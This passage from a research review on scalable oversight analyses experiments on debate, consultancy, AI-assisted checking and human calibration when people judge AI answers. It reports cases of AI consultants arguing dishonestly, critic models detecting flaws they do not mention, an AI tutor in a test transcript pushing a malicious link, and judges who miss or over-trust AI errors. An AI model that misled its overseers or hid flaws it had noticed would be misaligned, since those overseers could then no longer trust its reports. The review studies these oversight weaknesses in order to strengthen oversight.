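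With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) and their average confidence from 58 to 68. With consultancy, their confidence rose from 57 to 73, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully (51.3% to 48.8%). The confidence scale isn't a probability scale, so a rating of 73 doesn't necessarily mean a judge saw a 73% chance of being right. But the same people used the same scale both times, so their ratings before and after can be compared.

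Judges also changed their answers more often in consultancy than in debate, so consultancy judges weren't simply more stubborn. They were about as willing to give up a right answer as a wrong one, with about 20% switching from wrong to right and 22.5% from right to wrong. In debate, 21% switched to the right answer and only 4% switched away from it.

Most of the gain from debate came from people with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Among people with the true belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own. In the other four experiments, people with the false belief started at between 30% and 38%, so the debate group's 20% may have been low by chance, which would exaggerate its later improvement.

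In two further experiments, participants read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate than sixteen.

#### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Carro and colleagues also tested whether discarding less confident verdicts raises accuracy, using a pool of people from the debate and deliberation experiments. Accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts, 74.0% for those with confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with confidence of at least 85, a threshold that kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

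These percentages fit a pool of 217 people, with 60 above the highest threshold and 45 of those right. With only 60 people, chance could easily move the 75% by ten points in either direction. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 also brought almost no improvement.

Relative to how hard they found the task, these judges' confidence may have been at least as informative as that of Khan and colleagues' judges. These judges' more confident verdicts were 75% right, compared with 94% for Khan and colleagues' judges, but they were right only 61% of the time overall, so more of their right answers were lucky guesses. Under the signal detection model, an ideal judge with that accuracy who kept only the most confident 27.6% of their verdicts would be right on about 72% of them, which is consistent with the observed 75%. However, differences between people and questions can push a pooled figure above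 the model's ideal.

Even so, a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong. Developers who used only these verdicts as training labels would discard almost three quarters of their data and still have many wrong labels.

#### Whether unsure judges gain more

In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved accuracy by 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more for less confident judges than for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tentatively treat low confidence as a rough sign of a larger gap in ability between judge and debater. They compare their results with those of Kenton and colleagues, which fit the idea that debate works best when that gap is moderate. If the difference in Carro and colleagues' study is real, it could mean that people who know they are unsure make better use of the arguments.

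Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose that unsure people start out 45% correct and confident people 55% correct, and that reading a debate brings both groups to 60%. The unsure group gains 15 points and the confident group 5, because a group that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The unsure group's initial answers are also closer to guesses, so some of its wrong answers were bad luck that shouldn't recur when people answer again.

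Regression to the mean affects both protocols, so comparing debate with consultancy helps control for it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the least confident judges gained 20 points with debate and 7 with consultancy, while the most confident gained 1 point with debate and lost 5 with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore about 13 points for the least confident judges and 6 for the most confident. This difference is again in the direction Carro and colleagues found, but it depends on the roughly 30 debates that began with low confidence, and two or three different verdicts would remove it. There is currently no good evidence that unsure judges benefit more from debate, and there is fair reason to expect that they would appear to even if they did not.

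### A harder test that turned out easy

In all of these experiments, the judges could at least follow what the advisers were talking about. A New York University project tried to widen the gap between judges and advisers by asking people who cannot program to judge questions about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. Judges could question the models and use a search engine.

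Five people who had worked on Khan and colleagues' study judged ten debates and ten consultancies in each of two pilots. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo on fairly easy functions, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder ones. Both models have long been superseded.

| | Accuracy | Average probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1, debate | 8 of 10 | 75.5% |
| Pilot 1, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 82% |
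| Pilot 2, debate | 8 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Pilot 2, consultancy | 9 of 10 | 70% |

The last column is easy to misread as a measure of calibration, because even a well-calibrated judge can average less there than their accuracy. A judge who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence gives the correct answer a probability of 80% when right and 20% when wrong, for an average of 68%. The debate figures are roughly what well-calibrated judges would produce. The consultancy judges seem to have been underconfident, since a judge who is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence would average 82%. Ten verdicts are far too few to be sure of either conclusion.

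Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function, which looks like a standard routine for converting a number into another base but subtracts where that routine would divide. A judge who looked up base conversion could have become more confident in the wrong answer. But judges searched only about once or twice per session, and some searched for a variable name without realising that it has no meaning outside the function.

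The project's leader did not count the result against debate. Consultancy is a hard test only if dishonest consultants can mislead the judge, and these models were bad at misleading judges. Claude 3 Opus refused when the prompt hinted at deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Judges could also catch a consultant in a contradiction and conclude that the other answer was right. In the second pilot, judges' confidence in the correct answer was 87.5% when the consultant argued against it and 66% when the consultant argued for it, although only two of the ten consultants argued for a wrong answer.

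Michael and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4. Their judges were right in 87% of consultancies when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. A judge who catches a clumsy lie has good reason to be confident, but one who hears an honest consultant can't be sure they haven't missed a better lie. Confidence that depends on catching clumsy lies would probably become less reliable as models learn to argue well for false answers.

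The code debates therefore do not settle whether judges' confidence still tracks the truth when they lack the skill to follow the subject. In more recent experiments that included coding tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful accuracy advantage for debate over consultancy, but their judges were language models.

### From groups to individual judges

With competent advisers on both sides, people's confidence has generally been more trustworthy after debate than after consultancy. The pooled results can't support the claim that judges with better self-knowledge reach better verdicts, because they don't even show that individual judges can tell their own right verdicts from their wrong ones.

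Suppose ten judges each give 100 verdicts. Five always say 90% and are right 90% of the time, and the other five always say 60% and are right 60% of the time. Their pooled calibration curve is perfect, and keeping only verdicts above 75% confidence raises accuracy from 75% to 90% by removing the weaker judges. But each judge's confidence is the same for every verdict, so it can't show which of their own verdicts are wrong. Differences between questions can have a similar effect if everyone is confident on the easy ones.

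Pooling judges' ratings can also hide how well each judge knows when they are likely to be right. Suppose a cautious judge reports either 60% or 70% confidence, and a bold judge reports either 85% or 95%. Each is right 70% of the time at their lower rating and 90% of the time at their higher one, so both are equally good at telling their stronger verdicts from their weaker ones. But in the pooled data, as confidence rises, accuracy goes from 70% to 90%, back down to 70%, and up to 90% again, which looks like noise.

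Comparing each judge's calibration error with their accuracy wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose every judge in a group says 80% every time. The most accurate judges will have the smallest calibration errors if the group's accuracies range from 60% to 80%, but the largest if they range from 80% to 100%. Good calibration would therefore seem to go with good judgement in an overconfident group and with bad judgement in an underconfident one, even though no judge varies their confidence. Since the story experiments found overconfidence in consultancy and underconfidence in much of debate, the two protocols could yield opposite correlations for this reason alone.

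Khan and colleagues' data are the most promising for further analysis because they include about 45 test verdicts from each judge. Comparing each judge's confidence when right and when wrong, then averaging across the 21 judges, would show whether people can typically tell their correct verdicts from their incorrect ones. Testing whether the people who do this best are also the most accurate would require measuring their self-knowledge on a different set of questions.

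## Judging an AI's answer with research aids, critiques or suggestions

In everyday use, people judge an answer that the AI has chosen itself, as in open consultancy. To do better than always agreeing, a judge has to reject wrong answers, either because they have found a flaw or because they already know the right answer. An influential early result in scalable oversight may be due in large part to people who already knew the answers.

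### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Five people worked on each task. The experiment needed judges who knew less than the model, so the researchers dropped the best performer from each group because those two people beat the model without any help.

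| | Exam accuracy | Exam confidence | Exam calibration error | Story accuracy | Story confidence | Story calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 54% | 0.06 | 49% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Model alone | 57% | – | 0.06 | 59% | – | 0.07 |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | – | 0.16 | 67% | – | 0.17 |
| People with the model | 75% | 80% | 0.12 | 77% | 75% | 0.07 |

On both tasks, access to the model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, this turned slight underconfidence into overconfidence. On the stories, people working alone had been so underconfident that the increase brought their confidence close to their accuracy. The comparison is rough, because each person answered one set of 100 questions with the model and a different set without it, and saw the correct answer after every question.

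Bowman and colleagues also combined the four people's answers to each question by multiplying the probabilities they gave. The combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Multiplying treats the four people as independent, so if each puts 80% on the same answer, the combined confidence is more than 99.9%. But all four had talked to the same model, and could all have believed the same false claim.

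Participants reported that it helped to cross-examine the model, for example by resetting the conversation and asking the question another way. Recchia and colleagues' simpler explanation of the exam results is that people answered what they knew and deferred on the rest. They based this on the length of the conversations. In the original experiment, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were right most often when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such pattern for the stories, where people had seldom read enough to know the answer.

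A small calculation shows how much this strategy can achieve. Suppose that a person knows the answer to 40% of a set of two-answer questions and is right on 95% of those. On the rest they can only guess, so alone they score 68%. If they keep the questions they know and defer on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time, the team's accuracy is

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.83.

This beats both the person and the model, but the person has not caught any errors by examining the model's work. They defer to the model on 60 of every 100 questions, and they accept all 15 of the errors it makes on those questions.

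Someone with the same 68% accuracy who couldn't tell which answers they knew would have to pick at random which 40% of the questions to keep, and would do worse than if they deferred on all of them.

| Model's accuracy | Defer on everything | Keep the 40% they know | Keep a random 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 83% | 72.2% |
| 97% | 97% | 96.2% | 85.4% |

A person who knows which questions to keep scores 10.8 points higher than one who keeps them at random, whichever model they use. But with the 97% model, even this person lowers their score by keeping any questions, because they are right on only 95% of the ones they know. To improve on the model, a judge has to recognize questions on which they are more reliable than it is, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

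Some tasks have already reached this point. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave a set of short factual questions to people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Individual people answered 79.8% correctly, and the model answered 98.3% correctly. The researchers left this set out of their tests of combining the two because there was almost nothing left to gain.

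The same kind of calculation comes close to the 2022 exam result. Suppose people knew 46% of the four-choice questions, got 95% of those right, and guessed on the rest. They would score 57% alone, which matches their actual score. If they instead deferred to the model on the rest, and it was right on 57% of those, they would score 75%, which also matches the result. If the model was right on only half of those, they would score 71%. So answering the questions they knew and deferring on the others could account for most of the gain.

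That does not mean people merely deferred to the model. Someone doing that would need only one message, and people averaged more than four even on questions they answered correctly. They probably did some of both. A direct test would be to ask people how sure they were of each answer before they consulted the model, then check whether they kept the answers they were sure of. Bowman and colleagues asked for confidence only once per question, after the conversation.

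### What research does to confidence

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

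People's first answers were right 55% of the time, or 60% when they said they were doing more than "just guessing". The model was right 75% of the time, so people would on average have done better to defer to it even on questions they thought they knew something about. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, less often than the model's. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 it got right.

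In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and stuck with it, so those cases don't show that the person investigated well. In 40, the person drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together by probing it in different ways, or both. So people caught about a fifth of the model's errors by something like cross-examination. This may not work on later models, which might contradict themselves less.

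Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong, and they moved less towards the model's answer overall. But their final accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%), and their Brier scores were worse (0.376 against 0.329). Greater scepticism helps with the quarter of questions the model gets wrong, but it also lowers people's confidence in the model's correct answers to the rest.

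#### Twenty minutes of checking

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people access to the web and much more time. They hired 106 freelancers, each of whom worked through 48 two-answer questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. GPT-4 answered each question, with its reasoning, and was right on 75% of them. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's, again after reading it, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

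Final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so neither group beat a person who always agreed with GPT-4. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. That group was small, but the comparison suggests that people gained little from having both sources. A judge who knew when to trust each source should still have had some room to improve. If a researcher with 73% accuracy and a model with 75% accuracy made independent errors, at least one of them would be right on 93% of questions, though the errors were surely not independent, since some questions are hard for everyone.

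Research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. It would be reasonable to become more confident on first reading an answer from a model that is usually right. Becoming more confident in a wrong answer after checking it is harder to defend. If an answer is true, a piece of evidence e changes the log odds in its favour by log[P(e | true) / P(e | false)]. Averaged over the evidence a person might find, the change is

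Σ P(e | true) log[P(e | true) / P(e | false)],

which is never negative. So a judge who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, move away from wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and web sources on those questions may be misleading or hard for a layperson to understand. In that case, even careful people could have become more confident in the wrong answer. Research misled people on these questions, but the results can't show how much their own reasoning was at fault.

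Several participants' explanations point to the mistake of becoming surer that GPT-4 was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, judging a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and said they could have put 100% on it.

Finding no contradiction is reassuring only if the judge would probably have found one in a wrong answer. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, and research never turns up a contradiction when the answer is right. If the judge would find a contradiction in 80% of wrong answers, finding none should raise their confidence to 94%. If they would find one in only 20% of wrong answers, their confidence should rise to 79%. To know how much to raise their confidence, the judge must estimate how good they are at research in an unfamiliar field. This estimate is also a form of self-knowledge,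 but a confidence rating on the final verdict does not measure it separately.

People were somewhat sensitive to GPT-4's errors. Between their first and last ratings, they moved towards its answer by 0.72 less in log odds when it was wrong than when it was right. In the preliminary experiment, the average movements were 0.80 when the model was wrong and 1.51 when it was right. Those would take someone who starts at 50% to 69% and 82%, respectively.

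The research questions did not make people better at telling GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. People who received them moved just as far towards the wrong answers as the control group, but less far towards the right ones. This was partly because many of the questions were unhelpful. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

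A second wave of participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, but research still made them more confident in wrong answers. Their accuracy was 74% to 75%.

### Letting confidence decide who answers

An AI can also defer to people when it is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on a real oversight task, checking whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. The researchers had the AI rate each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of valid ratings that agreed.

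The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the result probably overstates the gain slightly. A range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

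Only the AI's self-knowledge mattered in this arrangement. Human raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but Jain and colleagues counted that response as wrong. This is a fair way to measure whether people can do the task, but it gives a rater who recognizes that they don't know the same score as one who confidently gives the wrong answer. The first rater's sentences could have gone to someone else.

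Xu and colleagues recorded both human and AI confidence over a wider range of tasks. They asked 420 people questions about science, logic, long stories, facts that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI might be behaving deceptively. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("completely certain"). They could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. On the 952 questions in the final test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time.

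Choosing between them by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. The study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 77.8%.

There were 85 questions that only the human majority got right and 266 that only the AI got right. A rule that sends questions to people therefore has to pick out the 85 without including too many of the 266. The best-performing rules picked out few of the 85. One sent only 9 of them to people, because GPT-5-mini was fairly confident on most of the others. On the deception transcripts, which supplied a third of the 85, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

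#### How informative people's confidence was

Xu and colleagues tested routing rules that used both people's confidence and the AI's. Adding people's confidence did not raise the best accuracy that routing by confidence could achieve, although it could in principle have made up for what the AI missed.

The calibration figures help to explain why. Before rescaling, the human majority answers had a Brier score of 0.253, no better than always saying 50%. Rescaling the ratings with a separate set of questions cut the calibration error from 0.158 to 0.038 and the Brier score to 0.222. That score is 0.028 below the accuracy term, which is 0.250 at 49.9% accuracy. People's confidence therefore contained some information that their poor use of the scale had hidden.

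Much of that information may have been about the type of question. The human majority was right on 83% of one set of deception transcripts but only 12.5% of the questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic problems. Someone who always gave the average human accuracy for each set as their confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.206, better than the 0.222 from people's own ratings. A developer deciding when to trust people on a mixture of tasks may therefore learn more from people's accuracy on each task than from their confidence.

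The figures describe majority answers, with confidence averaged over the people who agreed with the majority. Like the pooled debate results, they can't show how well each person's confidence tracked their own accuracy, so individuals may still have known when they were likely to be right. About 18 questions per participant is too few to measure this.

### Critiques, evidence and suggested answers

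A critique gives the judge a more specific claim to assess than the whole answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries by imitating examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, both in ordinary summaries and in ones people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed able to detect flaws that they didn't point out, so a judge could not safely treat a lack of criticism as a sign that a summary was sound.

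A judge can find more flaws without judging better, because one who accepts every objection will also reject good work whenever the critic is wrong. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They also describe a trade-off in that study between writing comprehensive critiques and avoiding invented problems. People would have to recognize which objections are invented to improve on such a critic.

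We can tell whether judges check a critique or take it on trust by looking at what happens when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence, although their aid was a fact-checking report rather than a critique in the usual sense. The report broke a sentence into claims, quoted web pages, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of it, and one group saw no report. The table below covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, along with two aids that Xu and colleagues tested on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Each cell gives people's accuracy without and then with the aid.

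| Study and aid | When the AI's own answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64%, not significant |
| Jain and colleagues: the same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 71% → 86% | Significantly worse |
| Jain and colleagues: opposing reports for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |
| Xu and colleagues: the AI's two likeliest answers, explained | 44% → 61% | 19% → 25%, not significant |
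| Xu and colleagues: the question split into smaller tasks | 44% → 36%, not significant | 19% → 21%, not significant |

The reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and reduced accuracy when it was wrong, as one would expect if people largely took them on trust. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no report. Quotations and search results alone raised accuracy without detectable harm. People may have checked the evidence more carefully when they had to reach their own conclusion. Alternatively, the evidence may often have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, in which case trusting the evidence would have worked as well as checking it.

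Telling people that the AI was unsure didn't make them cautious enough. One group saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence, which was never much above 60% on these sentences. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. People who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants knew they could read the confidence figure as the chance that the verdict was right, so they should have relied very little on verdicts with confidence near 60%.

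The group that saw opposing reports, in effect a one-round debate, performed about as well as people with no help. The conflict between the reports seems to have kept people from blindly trusting either one, but it also removed the benefit of a correct report. People may have ignored both reports.

#### Noticing an error without knowing the answer

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Three people answered each question, giving 366 answers in total, and 36 more of these were right with the suggestions. The AI's main answer was right for 24 of the 36, so about two thirds of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. The other 12 were on questions where its main answer was wrong, and that improvement could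 easily be chance.

Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not much. When the AI was wrong, those who rejected its suggestions were right in only 28.9% of cases, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one. (The AI's second suggestion could be correct when its first was not.)

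If a question has only two possible answers, a judge who realizes that the AI is wrong also knows the right answer. Many of these questions had more than two options or were open-ended, so a judge could rightly suspect the AI's answer without knowing a better one. The useful response is then to pass the question to someone else. An experiment that scores only final answers gives judges no credit for this kind of suspicion, although it might be what an overseer most needs.

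Participants saw the suggestions before giving any answer or confidence rating, so it is also impossible to tell who changed their mind. Some may have abandoned a correct answer they felt unsure of, while others may never have had an answer of their own. Recording a verdict and a confidence rating before showing the aid, as Recchia and colleagues did with GPT-4's answers, would separate the two groups.

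Splitting a question into smaller tasks can also hide the question the judge needs to answer. GPT-5-mini broke each problem into parts, answered the parts it was confident about, asked people for help with the others and then put together a final answer. This helped with some questions that required several separate facts. But when GPT-5-mini was given a transcript in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, it created ten small tasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Its final answer was wrong for every deception transcript in this test. Even people who knew their own limits well had little chance to act on that knowledge, because GPT-5-mini almost never asked them about the deception.

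#### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated their tests with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided individual accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations and search results no longer helped, and the full report with the AI's verdicts and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Because the raters had improved, following weak advice was more likely to lower their accuracy, and they evidently did not discount it enough.

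Practice may also have raised the study's best result. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people with access to quotations and search results judged the sentences on which the AI was unsure, two points higher than when unaided people judged them. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and the aided ones from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In the final round, unaided people and the AI together reached 90.3%, so about half of the gain may have come from practice.

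## Attention, and noticing what one has missed

A judge who accepts a wrong answer may have hurried, or may have spent a long time on it without looking at the one detail that shows it is wrong. In either case, a judge who realized what they had left unchecked could go back to it, or at least lower their confidence. It therefore helps to distinguish how much time and activity a judge puts in, whether they look at the deciding evidence, and whether they know when they haven't.

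Time and activity are the easiest of these to record, so researchers often use them as a stand-in for the others, but they can be a poor one. In one programming task from a recent experiment, a function had to total a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Someone could rerun the supplied example for hours without learning anything about refunds, while entering a charge and an equal refund would take seconds and show that the total isn't zero.

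### Supervising a coding agent

That experiment grew out of interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interviewees checked AI output less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time and when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One of them was startled into paying attention when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

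The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the tests supplied with the task. In the last two it visibly failed those tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers logged participants' actions, tracked their eye movements, and measured their heart rate and breathing. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the final code and how thoroughly they had checked it.

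Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The table shows how many attempts reached each stage of checking. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round.

| Stage reached | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
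| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects without targeted testing. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so that alone can't explain who succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In six of those, the participant relied on the supplied tests. Another 23 involved only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and five involved tests for some other problem. In five more failures, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. In the remaining four, the participant saw the defect but failed to fix it.

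Participants seldom suspected that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the failures. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't, and in the second it was 4.22 and 3.94. Those gaps are in the right direction but too small to be much use. Confidence also varied little between tasks. Only one person in 12 fixed the hardest defect, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08, close to the overall average of 4.13.

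This may be because finding and fixing a defect, though reassuring, also shows that the agent makes mistakes and may have made others. Finding nothing is also reassuring, as it was for Recchia and colleagues' participants, unless the person asks whether their checks could have exposed a defect.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while their average confidence barely changed. In the second round they chose better checks and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion rather than skill. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap.

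#### Knowing how hard one has looked

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The average thoroughness rating was 4.14 for silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them rated their thoroughness higher on the task they got right, and one rated it lower. People also gave higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer than usual for them or ran the code more often.

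So participants may have known that they had checked less without concluding that the code was more likely to be wrong. However, they rated their thoroughness after finishing each task, so finding a defect may have raised the rating by giving them good evidence that they had checked well. The ratings were also little use for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough didn't spend significantly longer or run the code significantly more often than others.

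Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Six people fixed both of their silent defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed neither. These numbers are close to the roughly 6, 17 and 13 expected if everyone had the same 39% chance on every task, so two tasks per person are too few to show who is a good overseer.

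Visible failures may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the effect may not be real.

### What time, typing and eye movements can show

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that taking longer helps people find defects. Average times by task don't suggest that it helps either, since people spent 8.7 minutes on the task with the hardest defect and 6.1 minutes on the one with the easiest.

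An experiment in which people only have to give a verdict avoids the problem of repair time. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's output. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. On average, they took 123 seconds to catch an incorrect assertion, 97 seconds to wrongly accept one, and 103 seconds to rightly accept a correct one. The gap between the first two times is much smaller than in the coding-agent study. Someone who accepts an assertion after 100 seconds could therefore easily be right or wrong, and their confidence would not help to tell which. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, whether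 or not the programmer judged them correctly.

Long reading times can also be a sign of difficulty. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people choose the more helpful of two AI responses. The text was blurred except where participants placed the mouse, which showed what each person read. Agreement between annotators was lower when they read for longer and higher when they reread a response. Annotators tended to skip the later parts of responses. The response they went back to was most often the one they chose, which could mean that they were confirming a choice rather than testing it. These questions had no correct answers, so higher agreement doesn't show that annotators were more accurate.

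Activity logs also capture little of people's reading and thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that, on silent defects they fixed, participants spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on those they missed. Cursor movement and typing speed didn't distinguish the two. Work records like those of Sinha and Pandey's bookkeepers could easily count the most useful minutes as idle.

Eye tracking did no better. In data pooled across everyone's tasks, people who fixed silent defects moved their eyes less often and made smaller movements, which might suggest careful reading. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the differences in these movements were no longer significant. These people also had more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute on the task they got right, the reverse of the pooled pattern. The pooled differences probably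 reflected who tended to find defects, not what people did when they found one. These measures also don't show whether the eyes rested on the faulty line. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure at all.

### Noticing manipulation in a debate

In a debate, each side tries to direct the judge's attention. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story, without reading the story. For 297 of them, one side used rhetoric aimed at a known bias, such as the tendency to mistake a longer argument for a better one. That side was equally likely to accuse the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The other 72 judges read a debate without such rhetoric.

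The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used the rhetoric, 49.7% when its opponent did, and 70.8% when neither did. The 8.6-point effect is about half the difference between the first two figures. Compared with debates without the rhetoric, using it gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing, though chance may explain some of this imbalance because the group without rhetoric was small. The researchers also kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one of six model judges, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of the effect of persuasive rhetoric in general.

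Judges were right only slightly more than half the time, with or without the rhetoric, so there was little accuracy above chance for their confidence to reflect. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the debates with rhetoric, each additional point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of having sided with the debater who used it, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Familiarity with the particular bias made no difference.

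After giving their verdict, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating. Of those who read a debate with rhetoric, 55% said they had, but so did 49% of those who read one without it. These two figures are enough to calculate d′, which here measures how well people can tell whether a flaw is present. The table compares the result with those of Kaufman and Murali and *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of them.

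| What people had to notice | Reported when present | Reported when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric in a debate (Liu and colleagues) | 55% | 49% | 0.17 |
| An incorrect assertion about code (Kaufman and Murali) | 49% | 26% | 0.62 |
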